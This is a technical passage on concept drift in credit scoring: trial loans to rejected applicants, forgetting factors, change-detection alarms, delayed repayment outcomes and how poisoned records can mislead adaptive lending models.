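To notice a change in familiar applicants, a lender has to keep making trial loans to them even after it seems clear whether they repay. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested trial lending on three real data sets and found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also found that experimenting improved the quality of the lender's rejections, but that a lender judging the policy by accuracy would choose not to experiment.

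Suppose a lender that would otherwise reject 1,000 applicants a month approves 20 of them at random, charging the microfinance lender's 35% interest, at which it breaks even if 74% of borrowers repay. If 60% of the rejected applicants would repay, each trial loan loses 19% of its value on average, and the 20 loans together lose the value of 3.8 loans a month. If the repayment rate rises to 85%, each loan would earn 14.75% on average, and a lender that refuses all 1,000 applicants forgoes profit equal to the value of about 147 loans a month.

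The lender might investigate whenever 17 or more of the 20 repay. With no change, the probability of that is

Σₖ C(20, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.6%, for k = 17 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k borrowers out of 20. That amounts to one false alarm in about five years.

| Repayment rate among rejected applicants | Result of 20 trial loans | Result of approving all 1,000 | Chance of 17 or more repayments |
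|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.8 | −190 | 1.6% |
| 78% | +1.1 | +53 | 33% |
| 85% | +3.0 | +147 | 65% |

If the repayment rate rose to 85%, the lender would need between one and two monthly groups on average before the alarm went off. Making 50 trial loans a month and setting the alarm at 38 repayments would cost 9.5 units and raise the chance of detection in any one month to 97%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

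After an alarm, the lender should make more trial loans before approving everyone. Seventeen repayments out of 20 are compatible with a true repayment rate from about 62% to 97%, and if the rate is 62%, approving all 1,000 applicants would lose more than 160 units a month.

The outcome window limits what the trials are worth. With a 12-month window, the lender would learn of the change about 13 or 14 months after it happened. An improvement that lasted only a year would be over by then. If it lasted two years, the lender would have about ten months to profit from it, which would be worth about 1,475 units, enough to pay for 32 years of trials.

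The lender also needs to give trial loans extra weight when it measures its overall performance. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes data with outcomes for every approved case but only a random fraction of rejected ones, and corrects for the imbalance. Suppose the lender in the example also approves 500 applicants by score. If 450 of them repay, along with 12 of the 20 trial borrowers, the raw repayment rate is 89%. If each trial borrower counts 50 times, to represent all 1,000 rejected applicants, the rate for the whole applicant pool is 70%.

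Some recent bandit algorithms that restart after an alarm schedule such trials automatically. The procedure in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) tries every option in a fixed rotation, and a lender could rotate its trials through groups of rejected applicants in the same way. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) makes trials less frequent the longer it goes without an alarm, and frequent again after one. This saves money in stable periods but delays detection of a change that follows a long one. The method in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) directs trials towards options whose results suggest a change, and in simulations it detected about 6–24% more changes than a fixed rotation.

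### Objections to random approval

The trial loans cost the lender 3.8 units a month, and they can also harm borrowers. At a 60% repayment rate, eight of the 20 trial borrowers default each month, or 96 people a year. The lender expected to lose money on these loans when it made them. Chien and colleagues warn that applicants may take an offer as a sign that they can afford the loan, and that a default can damage their credit scores and keep them from borrowing later.

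Random approval can also give opposite answers to two people with identical forms. Chien and colleagues regard it as fair to individuals because every rejected applicant has the same chance of a trial, though they note that its legality depends on the context. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal will struggle to explain why someone identical got the loan. Random approval is also slow to reach small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the 1,000 rejected applicants, 20 random trials a month reach one of its members every five months on average.

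Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose reducing the cost and the harm by limiting trials to applicants whose scores fall a limited distance below the cut-off. If 72% of them repay, 20 loans lose about 0.6 units instead of 3.8, and five or six borrowers default instead of eight. The lender would still miss an improvement among people with much lower scores. Chien and colleagues tested the opposite policy, which favours the lowest-scoring applicants. It did slightly better than uniform random approval in some simulations and worse in others, and it places the most risk on the people most likely to default.

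The other proposal is to start with a small loan or a card with a low limit. At a tenth of the usual size, the trials in the example would cost 0.38 units a month, and a defaulter would owe a tenth as much. But Yang and colleagues point out that someone may repay a small loan and still default on a large one. If 80% of rejected applicants repay small loans when only 60% would repay full-sized ones, there is a 41% chance that at least 17 out of 20 will repay even if nothing has changed. So the lender would have to set its alarm using past results from small loans.

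Instead of lending to rejected applicants itself, a lender can obtain credit-bureau records of how they repaid other lenders. Those loans may differ in size and price, and the borrowers are still a selected group because another lender approved them. Bureau ratings are a weaker substitute for repayment records. When Kozodoi and colleagues used the ratings to label Monedo's rejected applicants, the bad rate among applicants the model would accept was 25.1%, compared with 23.9% when rejected applicants were ignored. People whom every lender refuses leave no repayment record. Chien and colleagues say about 26 million Americans cannot get credit because they have no credit history.

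## Forgetting old loans at British lenders

A lender learns how its approved borrowers repay without making trial loans, and it can update its model with each new outcome. Statisticians at Imperial College London tried this on the British personal loans that Hand had used to illustrate population drift. Their models adjusted as outcomes arrived and gave older loans steadily less weight. They performed slightly better than a model that never changed in one comparison and no better in another. The group later described a credit-card lender whose default rate jumped, but discarding the old data did not help.

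### Three ways to discard old loans

A sliding window keeps the latest loans and drops the rest. *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018) describes how to maintain a window of W loans. The software adds each new loan to a queue and to the running totals. Once the queue is longer than W, the software removes the oldest loan and subtracts its contribution from the totals. Lenders can also define the window by time. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) retrains a model every year on the previous three years, so the model for 2015 uses loans from 2012 to 2014.

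A forgetting factor, λ, gradually reduces the weight of old loans. A loan k periods old has weight λᵏ, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which researchers call the memory. With λ = 0.95, the memory is 20 periods. If a change occurs after a long run of data, the data from after the change make up 1 − 0.95ᵏ of the total weight k periods later. That share passes half after 14 periods and 90% after 45.

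The lender can also run a statistical test for a change and restart the model when the test detects one. Taylor, in *Statistical Aspects of Classification in Drifting Populations*, tried a similar early method on credit-industry data, using monitoring like that in factory quality control to decide when to update. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) calls fixed windows and fixed forgetting factors "blind" because they discard data at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A method that responds to a change detector is "informed".

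Blind forgetting has a permanent cost. If one period's figure has variance σ², the variance of the weighted average settles at

σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

For λ = 0.95, this equals the variance of a plain average over 39 periods. Collecting data for longer does not reduce it further, even if borrowers' behaviour stays the same for decades. The table shows the trade-off for a lender that sees 100 outcomes per period and has a true default rate of 4%.

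| Forgetting factor | Memory, in periods | Periods until new data hold half the weight | Typical error in the default rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.14 |

A sliding window of 39 periods gives estimates as noisy as those from a forgetting factor of 0.95. After an abrupt change, new loans take 20 periods to make up half the weight in the window, compared with 14 periods with the forgetting factor. After 39 periods, the window contains no loans from before the change, while the forgetting factor still gives them 14% of the weight.

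A forgetting factor means little unless we know how often it is applied. The bank in Hand's study made about 75 loans per working day, so a factor of 0.95 applied at each loan would give a memory of about two hours' lending. Applied monthly, the same factor would give a memory of 20 months, and is equivalent to a daily factor of about 0.998.

### Updating a scorecard loan by loan

Adams, Tasoulis and colleagues (2010), in *Temporally-adaptive linear classification for handling population drift in credit scoring*, built forgetting into linear discriminant analysis. This classifier needs the average features of defaulters (μ₁) and of repayers (μ₀), a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary together, and the overall default rate π. An applicant with features x then has log odds of default

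log(p/(1 − p)) = log(π/(1 − π)) + (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2).

A change in π alters only the constant, whereas a change in the average defaulter or repayer can alter the weight on each feature.

When a borrower's outcome arrives, the model updates the totals for that borrower's class:

nₜ = λnₜ₋₁ + 1

mₜ = λmₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with μₜ = mₜ/nₜ

Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μₜ)(xₜ − μₜ)ᵀ, with Σₜ = Sₜ/nₜ.

All the totals start at zero, and λ = 1 weights every loan equally. The model combines the two classes' covariance matrices in proportion to their current shares of borrowers. The default rate has its own forgetting factor and its own running weight n:

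πₜ = (1 − 1/nₜ)πₜ₋₁ + yₜ/nₜ,

where yₜ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The lender can delete each loan after the update, because the totals contain everything the classifier needs.

Suppose past defaulters had held their jobs for two years on average, and the next defaulter had held theirs for six. With a memory of 20, the average rises to 2.2 years. If all defaulters count equally and this one is the thousandth, the average rises to only 2.004 years.

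The model reduces the weight of older borrowers in a class only when a new member of that class arrives. If 10% of borrowers default and both classes use a forgetting factor of 0.95, new defaulters make up half the weight in their class after 14 defaults, or about 140 loans. New repayers make up half the weight in theirs after about 16 loans. To forget both classes at the same pace, a lender that keeps 0.95 for defaulters would need a factor of about 0.994 for repayers.

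The factor can also adjust itself. Adams and colleagues used the rule

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ − α ∂ξₜ²/∂λ,

where ξₜ is the latest prediction error and α is a small step size. If a shorter memory would have predicted the newest outcome better, λ falls. Suppose a model estimates a default rate of 5%, the next month's rate is 8%, and a factor of 0.94 instead of 0.95 would have given an estimate of 5.2%. In squared percentage points, the error would have been 7.8 instead of 9, so the gradient is about 120. With α = 0.0001, the factor drops to about 0.938. A month that was bad only by chance would have the same effect. Adams and colleagues warn that performance is very sensitive to α, and they keep λ within fixed limits.

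### Small gains on 92,258 loans

The test used Hand's 92,258 loans from 1993 to 1997, with 20 features for each borrower, and defined default in the usual way, as three months' arrears. An earlier presentation of the work, *Temporally adaptive classification in consumer banking applications* (Adams, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2009), compared the forgetting models with a static model, a model rebuilt every year and a sliding window of fixed width. All the models used linear discriminant analysis. The static model was trained on the first year's loans and never updated.

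Each month, every model "accepted" the same proportion of borrowers, and the researchers measured the bad rate, which is the share of those borrowers who went bad. The data covered only applicants the bank had approved.

All the forgetting models beat the static one, but the improvement was small, according to the 2009 presentation. The sliding window performed about as well as the static model. Adams and colleagues concluded in 2010 that their method also outperformed periodic rebuilding. They plotted the gains on an axis labelled "Proportional Improvement (%)" that runs from −0.03 to 0.33. If these numbers are percentages, as labelled, an improvement at the top of the axis would lower a 5% bad rate to 4.98%. If they are fractions, it would lower the rate to about 3.4%. The percentage reading fits better with the presentation's description of the improvement as small.

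A well-chosen fixed factor beat the self-tuning one. A lender would find this hard to apply, because the researchers could compare fixed factors with hindsight that a bank in 1994 would not have had. The self-tuning factors also jumped sharply around calendar events, so some of their adjustments may have been responses to short-lived disturbances.

The experiment assumed that every model received each borrower's outcome before the next update, which is much earlier than is realistic. Adams and colleagues themselves call this assumption naive.

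The group also applied forgetting to logistic regression, which lenders use more often. Its weights cannot be updated exactly from a few running totals, so *Temporally adaptive estimation of logistic classifiers on data streams* (Anagnostopoulos, Tasoulis and colleagues, 2009) approximates the log-likelihood, which measures fit, with a quadratic function that is easy to update.

*Adaptive consumer credit classification* (Pavlidis, Tasoulis and colleagues, 2012) presented an online logistic regression for credit applications and reported potentially significant improvements over standard methods. According to Sousa, Gama and Brandão in *The roles of short-term and long-term memory in credit scoring*, those improvements came from artificial data. On the same bank's 92,258 real loans, the adaptive model could not outperform a static model built on the loans from 1993.

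The 2012 paper used the H-measure, which Hand developed as an alternative to the AUC and the closely related Gini coefficient. Imperial College London's *Improved scorecard evolution methods impacting financial services* explains that, in some uses, the Gini coefficient amounts to judging different models by different standards. The changes of metric and classifier may both have contributed to the different conclusions about the same loans. Neither conclusion suggests that the bank lost much by leaving its model unchanged for a few years.

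Plasse and Adams (2017), in *Improving Credit Scoring Performance Using Delay-Aware Streaming Analytics*, accounted for delays in learning loan outcomes. If an outcome arrives τ days after the application, their model gives it weight λ^τ, the weight it would have had by then if it had arrived immediately. They tested this on over 36,000 British personal loans from 1994 and 1995. The data did not record when outcomes became known, so they invented plausible dates. The forgetting model achieved an AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.768 for logistic regression. Some combinations of forgetting factors produced an AUC less than three-quarters of logistic regression's.

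Delays can also distort the estimated default rate. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, the lender learns of defaults after 90 days and of repayments after 365, and λ is 0.99 per day. Defaults enter with a weight of 0.40 and repayments with 0.03, which gives an estimated default rate of 64%. If λ is 0.999, the estimate is 13%. The AUC at any given time would not show this error, because a wrong overall rate does not change the ranking of applicants.

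Using only recent loans worked better in the American mortgage market, which went through a severe shock. Sousa and colleagues studied 16.7 million mortgages issued between 1999 and early 2013. Each year they built new scorecards, using either recent loans only or all loans so far. In their 2015 draft, the scorecards built on recent loans ranked borrowers better throughout, most clearly from 2007 onwards. The published version, *Dynamic credit score modeling with short-term and long-term memories*, favours a long memory outside shocks. Dropping older loans added little noise because even 2011, the full year with the fewest new loans, had 556,000, whereas the British bank made about 19,000 a year.

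### A jump in defaults that a restart could not fix

Anagnostopoulos, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Handling the risk of obsolete information*, examined 4,635 credit-card accounts opened over about two years from 2008, of which 755 defaulted within 12 months. A simple sequential test found abrupt changes in the default rate. The researchers then built a deliberately simple scorecard that used only whether the customer owned a home. A version trained on accounts from May 2008 clearly deteriorated over the following months, so they restarted it in January 2009, but this brought no advantage.

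They explain that the overall default rate had changed, but there was little evidence of a change in the separate rates for homeowners and for everyone else. Similarly, in the job-tenure example, the overall default rate rose when fewer long-employed people applied. The old model already had the correct probability for each group, so restarting it would not have corrected anything.

The choice of metric made the result even more likely. The H-measure depends on how a model ranks people, not on the probabilities it assigns, and a scorecard with one yes-or-no feature produces only two scores. A rebuilt scorecard so simple has the same H-measure as the old one as long as it still rates homeowners as safer. If both groups' default rates had risen by half, the restart would have corrected the probabilities that a lender compares with its cut-off but left the H-measure unchanged. The case therefore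 shows only that a restart cannot improve this scorecard's ranking, not that the lender should have kept its old data.

The evidence that repayment was stable within each group is also weak, because the lender opened only roughly 190 accounts a month. In a group of 100 accounts with a 16% default rate, chance alone typically shifts the monthly rate by almost four percentage points, enough to hide a moderate change.

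### When rebuilding is the wrong response

Falling accuracy can mean that applicants have become harder to tell apart. At the lender where long-employed applicants default 4% of the time and others 12%, job tenure gives an AUC of 0.62 when 80% of applicants are long-employed. If that share rises to 98%, the AUC falls to 0.52, because almost everyone now has the same score. Both predicted default probabilities are still correct, so rebuilding the same scorecard cannot restore the lost accuracy.

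An applicant-mix shift can do real damage, however, if the model is misspecified, as when a straight line approximates a curve. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and past values of x are spread evenly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best straight line is

y = 2x − 0.75.

If the applicants then move to values around x = −1, this line predicts −2.75 at that point, but the correct value is 1. A line fitted to the new applicants would have a slope of −2. The relationship between x and y has not changed, but the old model is now badly wrong and a restart would help. A lender that responded only to repayment shifts would miss this problem.

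A restart can also make a model worse. At the card lender, one month of new accounts would contain about 31 defaults. A logistic regression using age, time at the current address, employment, housing and application channel would need 14 weights besides its constant, so there would be only about two defaults per weight. Weights estimated from so little data could easily be less accurate than the outdated estimates.

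If the lender detects a change six months after it happens and restarts from the date of the alarm, it also loses about 1,100 accounts that already reflect the new conditions. A restart can also be an overreaction to gradual change, when last year's borrowers still resemble this year's. In a flexible model that makes separate predictions for different kinds of applicants, accuracy may fall because unfamiliar applicants have arrived, even though the old data are still useful for the familiar ones.

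Anagnostopoulos and colleagues recommend watching the model's estimated weights instead of its accuracy alone, and replacing old estimates only partly:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × estimate from recent data.

An η of 0 keeps the old estimate, and an η of 1 discards it. The researchers choose the η that best predicts the next outcomes. If the old default rate is 16%, the latest month's is 24% and the following month's is 18%, the best η is 0.25. With 190 accounts, though, that 18% has a typical random error of 2.8 percentage points, so the best η could easily have been anywhere from 0 to about 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that the choice can be very noisy. The lender could reduce the noise by averaging over several months, but would then respond more slowly to a real change.

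## Change alarms tested on lenders' repayment records

A lender that averages several months of defaults before reacting can be more certain that repayment has changed, but it responds later. A change alarm sets a rule for when to react by signalling when recent outcomes differ from earlier ones by more than chance would usually produce. Researchers have tested alarms, and models with built-in alarms, on the records of a card company and several Brazilian lenders. One alarm gave a warning ten months before another on the same data, but models that updated every month rarely beat models that stayed fixed.

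### Four rules for raising an alarm

Most alarms track a model's errors, coding each prediction as x = 1 if it was wrong and x = 0 if it was right. A lender that sees outcomes only for approved applicants can observe only one kind of error, a default, so its observed error rate is its default rate.

Gama and three co-authors introduced the drift detection method in 2004. It calculates the error rate p over all n outcomes so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It also stores p_min and s_min, the values at the moment when p + s was lowest. A warning begins when

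p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min,

and the alarm goes off when the left side reaches p_min + 3s_min. The lender saves the loans that arrive after the warning and uses them to refit the model if the alarm follows.

Because p covers the whole history, the method takes longer to detect a change as that history grows. Suppose the default rate jumps from 5% to 10%, and defaults occur at exactly these rates. The alarm comes about 390 loans after the jump if 1,000 loans preceded it, and about 960 after if 10,000 did. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a successor that discards old outcomes and detects changes earlier.

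The Page–Hinkley test, which grew out of a 1954 paper on quality inspection by the statistician E. S. Page, adds up how far each outcome exceeds the running average x̄:

mₜ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ).

The small allowance δ makes the total mₜ drift downwards while nothing changes. The alarm goes off when mₜ rises more than a threshold h above its lowest point.

A lender that knows its normal default rate can run a version of this test by hand. Suppose it records 100 outcomes a month, of which five are normally defaults, and sets the allowance at two. Each month it adds the number of defaults to a running total, subtracts seven (the normal five plus the allowance) and replaces any negative result with zero. It raises the alarm when the total reaches five. With 4, 6, 8 and 5 defaults in the first four months, the total is 0, 0, 1 and 0. The default rate then doubles to 10%, and the next two months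 bring 9 and 12 defaults. The total rises to 2 and then 7, so the lender raises the alarm in the second month after the change.

The threshold determines how the lender trades false alarms against delay. The averages below start from a total of zero.

| Total that triggers the alarm | Average time to a false alarm at 5% | Average delay after a jump to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 months | 1.4 months |
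| 5 | 9.5 years | 2.3 months |
| 8 | about 75 years | 3.3 months |

Waiting about one more month cuts false alarms to roughly an eighth. The wait is worthwhile for detecting a large jump, but the allowance makes the test poor at detecting small ones. If the default rate rises only to 7%, the total does not tend to climb, and the alarm is triggered only if unusually many borrowers happen to default by chance.

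The third rule uses a moving average. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, compare a quick average of the errors,

Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λxₜ,

with p̂, the plain average of all errors so far. Here λ is the weight of the newest outcome. The alarm goes off when

Zₜ > p̂ + Lσ, where σ ≈ √(p̂(1 − p̂)λ/(2 − λ)).

The multiplier L depends on how many outcomes the user wants between false alarms. Ross and colleagues worked out formulas for L in advance, so the false-alarm rate stays roughly constant as p̂ changes. They consider this control over false alarms the main advantage over rival methods, whose users cannot tell how many alarms are likely to be false.

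Their recommended λ of 0.2 gives a memory of only five outcomes, which is too short for rare defaults. With a 5% default rate and a target of one false alarm per 100 loans, their formula sets the alarm limit at 22.8%. Two defaults no more than eight loans apart are enough to cross it. Common targets also allow too many false alarms for a busy lender. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) describes 200–370 observations between false alarms as typical. At the British bank's pace of 75 loans per working day, a chart updated with every loan would raise a false alarm every three to five working days.

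False alarms are harmful if the lender discards its model after each one. Ross and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which two classes swapped places partway through. In one problem, when the swap came after 50 observations, a chart tuned to give a false alarm every 100 observations led to 63% accuracy, compared with 59% for one tuned to every 600. When the swap came after 200 observations, both settings led to 71%, because the more sensitive chart had more time to raise false alarms before the swap. Without any alarm, accuracy was 51–52%.

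ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent outcomes and tries different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. It drops the older part if the two average error rates differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4W/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

W is the number of outcomes in the window, n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, and δ, which here is not the Page–Hinkley allowance, limits the risk of a false alarm. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so the lender doesn't have to choose its length. However, ADWIN can need many loans to detect a change. With δ = 0.002 and two equal parts, it needs about 6,900 loans in each to tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%, because this formula assumes the largest variance an error rate could have. Common software uses a version that needs fewer loans when errors are rare. Neither version accounts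 for recent loans whose outcomes aren't yet final.

Khan and Sadaoui compared several alarms and found that none was best in every case. Among those modelled on factory control charts, one based on Fisher's exact test did best on simulated abrupt changes but worst on two real data sets, about electricity prices and network intrusions. The moving-average chart was among the most reliable overall. All their data sets had balanced classes, whereas defaults are usually a small minority in loan data.

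### A repayment shift that the error rate misses

Repayment can change without changing the error rate. Suppose the lender in the job-tenure example charges enough interest to approve both groups. Later, the default rate rises from 4% to 6% among the long-employed, who make up 80% of borrowers, and falls from 12% to 4% among the others. The overall default rate is still 5.6%, so an alarm that tracks it doesn't go off, even though the model now ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

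Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, therefore monitor the gradient of the model's log-likelihood. This "score vector" (not to be confused with a credit score) has one entry per weight, and shows in which direction a new outcome would push that weight. For logistic regression, the entry for feature x is

(y − p)x,

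where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Over the training data each entry averages zero, since otherwise a different weight would have fitted better. If x is 1 for long-employed borrowers and 0 for others, the shift in the example moves the average entry from 0 to 0.8 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.016. In 10,000 loans, that is 160 more defaults among the long-employed than the model predicted.

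Ross and colleagues had set such cases aside as very rare, and as not urgent because accuracy does not fall. Zhang and colleagues reply that updating the model could have raised accuracy. Such cases also matter in lending because the lender in the example is now charging the wrong group more.

To separate a shift from noise, their method takes a moving average z of the score vectors and combines its entries into a single number,

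T² = (z − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score vector in a stable period and Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores. The alarm goes off when T² exceeds a limit that it rarely crossed in the stable period.

The score-vector alarm was tested on 196,587 customers of a large card company, of whom 3,536 (1.8%) defaulted within nine months of opening an account. A logistic regression and a small neural network were fitted to data from 2003 to 2005, the alarm limit was set on data from 2006, and monitoring ran from January 2007 to August 2008. The moving average covered roughly the latest 1,000 customers, or a week's worth. The score-vector alarm signaled consistently from about March 2007, while a moving-average chart of the same model's errors did not do so until about January 2008.

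Separate charts for each weight suggested what had changed. Because customers' features are correlated, a change in one weight also shifts the score-vector entries for other weights. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the vector by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the data tie the weights together. The corrected chart for the intercept had been above its centre line since about June 2006, meaning that customers with the same features were defaulting more often. Meanwhile, the appropriate weight for the company's older credit score kept falling.

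The ten-month lead is the gap between two alarms. Neither alarm's detection delay can be measured, because nobody knows when the customers' behaviour changed. The alarm limit was probably too high, since it was based on 2006, when repayment already seemed to be worsening. The timing of the outcomes might have had the opposite effect and made an alarm more likely. Defaulters entered the data on the day they defaulted, but other customers entered nine months after opening their accounts. If defaults come after six months on average and the number of new accounts grows by 3% a month, the defaulters come from a group of accounts about 9% larger than the repayers' group. A change in the company's growth could therefore look like a change in repayment. T² can also rise when only the applicant mix changes, which is one reason the authors recommend checking the separate charts as well.

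### Monthly learners on Brazilian loans

After an alarm, the lender still has to decide what to do. Stream learners, which are online learners designed for data streams, often have built-in alarms and respond to them automatically. Barddal and colleagues compared four stream learners with conventional models on three sets of Brazilian loans. The first was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that adds a branch once there is enough data to identify the best split with confidence. The second was a Hoeffding tree that uses ADWIN to remove branches that have become inaccurate. The other two, leveraging bagging and the adaptive random forest, average many such trees and replace those that trigger an alarm.

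The researchers measured performance with the KS statistic, which is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the share of defaulters scoring below a cut-off and the smaller share of repayers scoring below it. The conventional models stayed fixed during the test months, while the stream learners trained on each month's outcomes immediately after scoring that month.

| Lender | Loans | Default rate | Outcome window | Best fixed model | Best stream learner |
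|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed lender | 315,539 | 13% | 6 months | Logistic regression, 23.35 | Adaptive random forest, 23.82 |
| Car-finance company | 50,401 | 2% | 2 months | Logistic regression, 22.67 | Leveraging bagging, 22.48 |
| Large bank | 97,226 | 26% | 3 months | Random forest, 51.71 | Adaptive random forest, lower in every test month |

The difference at the first lender was not statistically significant. Both fixed models in the other rows were significantly better than their rivals, though the gap at the car-finance company was tiny. Barddal and colleagues still see a case for stream learners, because a lender can update them without building a new model.

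The test favoured the stream learners by giving them loan outcomes too early. At the first lender, it covered loans from April to August 2017, and the stream learner trained on April's outcomes before scoring May's loans. With a six-month window, those outcomes would not have been known until October. In real use, the stream learner would have scored all the test loans without training on any of their outcomes. The fixed model also benefited from early outcomes, because its training data included March loans whose windows closed in September. The researchers tuned both kinds of model to do well in the test period, so the KS figures are probably too high for both.

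These data could not show how fast a learner recovers from an abrupt change. The researchers describe the car-finance data as quite stable, and their index of month-to-month shifts in scores stayed below the usual 10% warning level. Learners designed to adapt to change gained little under these conditions, even when they received outcomes earlier than a lender could.

A lender can also combine fixed and stream models, as Barddal, Enembreck and colleagues did on the same three data sets in *Combining Slow and Fast Learning for Improved Credit Scoring*. They tried taking the lowest, highest or average predicted probability of default, and feeding the models' predictions into a logistic regression. This last method gave the best overall results at the first lender. At the car-finance company, the stream models alone did no better than logistic regression, but several combinations that included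 them beat the best fixed model.

The highest-probability rule also did well, but it responds only when repayment gets worse. If the fixed model predicts a 4% chance of default and the stream learner predicts 9%, the lender uses 9% and becomes more careful. If repayment improves and the fixed model predicts 9% while the stream learner predicts 4%, the lender still uses 9%. The researchers fitted the logistic combination only once, on the training period, so it would not give the stream learner more weight after a change. They also did not test a combination of fixed models alone, so the gains may have come simply from averaging out different models' mistakes.

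In *A new dynamic modeling framework for credit risk assessment*, Sousa, Gama and Brandão (2016) built a new model every month from either recent or all past data. They used 762,966 credit-card records from a Brazilian lender for 2009 and 2010, with a default rate of 27.3%. The rebuilt models consistently outperformed a static one. As in their mortgage study, they favour using recent data during a shock and a longer history at other times. Their winning entry in a 2013 forecasting competition, which used the same lender's data, had used the longest history they tried. To choose how much history to use, a lender therefore has to know whether it is in a shock, which is hard because repayment outcomes arrive late.

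### Why late outcomes dominate

After an abrupt change in new borrowers, the time a lender takes to recover is

outcome window + detection delay + rebuilding time.

For the lender with 100 loans a month, the window might be 12 months and the detection delay 2.3 months. Sousa and colleagues estimate that it takes 9–18 months to go from extracting the data to installing a new model. Even if this takes only 9 months, the full recovery takes about 23. If each loan earns $60 when repaid and costs $940 in default, a lender with a 10% default rate can expect to lose $40 per loan, or about $93,000 before the new model is installed. Tightening the cut-off as soon as the alarm goes off would save about $36,000 of that.

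Making the alarm more sensitive by lowering its trigger from 8 to 2 would save less than two of the 23 months and cause a false alarm every 15 months. Rebuilding the model faster saves more time, and an online learner can almost eliminate the rebuilding stage, but it still has to wait for repayment outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports that this wait is 12–36 months in consumer credit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports a wait of only days in card fraud, so methods that work well there may fail for loans.

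A recession shortens the wait because it also affects people who borrowed before it started. Even if it begins abruptly, though, the default rate among completed loans rises gradually. Suppose defaults are spread evenly over the 12-month window and the recession doubles the monthly risk. A loan whose window closes one month into the recession has spent only a twelfth of its window in the new conditions, so the default rate among completed loans rises from 5% to about 5.4%. After six months it is 7.5%. If defaults follow these averages, the running total in the worked example reaches 5 in the tenth month.

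Tests hide this delay when they supply outcomes immediately. Suppose an online learner uses a forgetting factor of 0.9 per month. With immediate outcomes, pre-change loans account for an average of 38% of the weight over the 24 months after a change. With a 12-month outcome window, they account for 80%. An experiment without the delay would therefore suggest that the learner relied mostly on post-change loans, when in practice it would still rely mostly on older ones.

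In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), writing from American Express, observe that much research on change detection assumes immediate outcomes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) makes the same criticism of adaptive learners. In their mortgage study, Sousa and colleagues tested each model on loans from the year after its training loans, but acknowledge that a completely realistic test needs at least a two-year window. They kept the shorter one so as not to lose their results for 2000, at the start of the housing boom. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* avoids this problem by training its models only on outcomes that have already arrived.

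One shortcut is to estimate a model's current performance from its own probabilities. If the model gives every new borrower a 5% chance of default, this method predicts a 5% default rate even when the true rate has risen to 10%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates typically become too optimistic when repayment patterns shift, because they depend on the probabilities still being correct.

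### Fraud waves and planted records

A model that adapts quickly to new data can also be quickly misled by bad data. Suppose a lender tracks a group's default rate with a monthly forgetting factor of 0.9, so the latest month has a tenth of the weight. The normal rate is 5%, but a fraud ring pushes it to 30% for one month before the lender shuts the ring down. The estimate jumps to 7.5%, above the lender's 6% cut-off, and takes nine normal months to fall back below 6%. With a factor of 0.99, the estimate would have risen to only 5.25%.

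If the lender refuses the whole group in the meantime, the mistake can become permanent, because the lender gets no new repayment data to correct it. With a long outcome window, the refusals might not begin until well after the fraud has ended.

Someone who deliberately submits false records can exploit the same sensitivity. Fifty false records make up 5% of the data for a learner that effectively relies on the latest 1,000 loans, but only 0.05% for a model that pools 100,000. False records can make good borrowers look risky or risky ones look good, and they can hide a real change by cancelling it out in the average. An alarm may make matters worse if it causes the lender to discard old, reliable data and retrain on the false records.

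In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), Korycki and Krawczyk found that existing detectors could not distinguish a genuine change from false data that imitated one. Their alternative, a neural network trained to recognise the structure of the incoming data, was more robust in experiments with injected false records. Such a method can help when false records look unusual, but if they look just like genuine loans, the lender needs evidence from outside the data, such as checks on borrowers' identities and payments.

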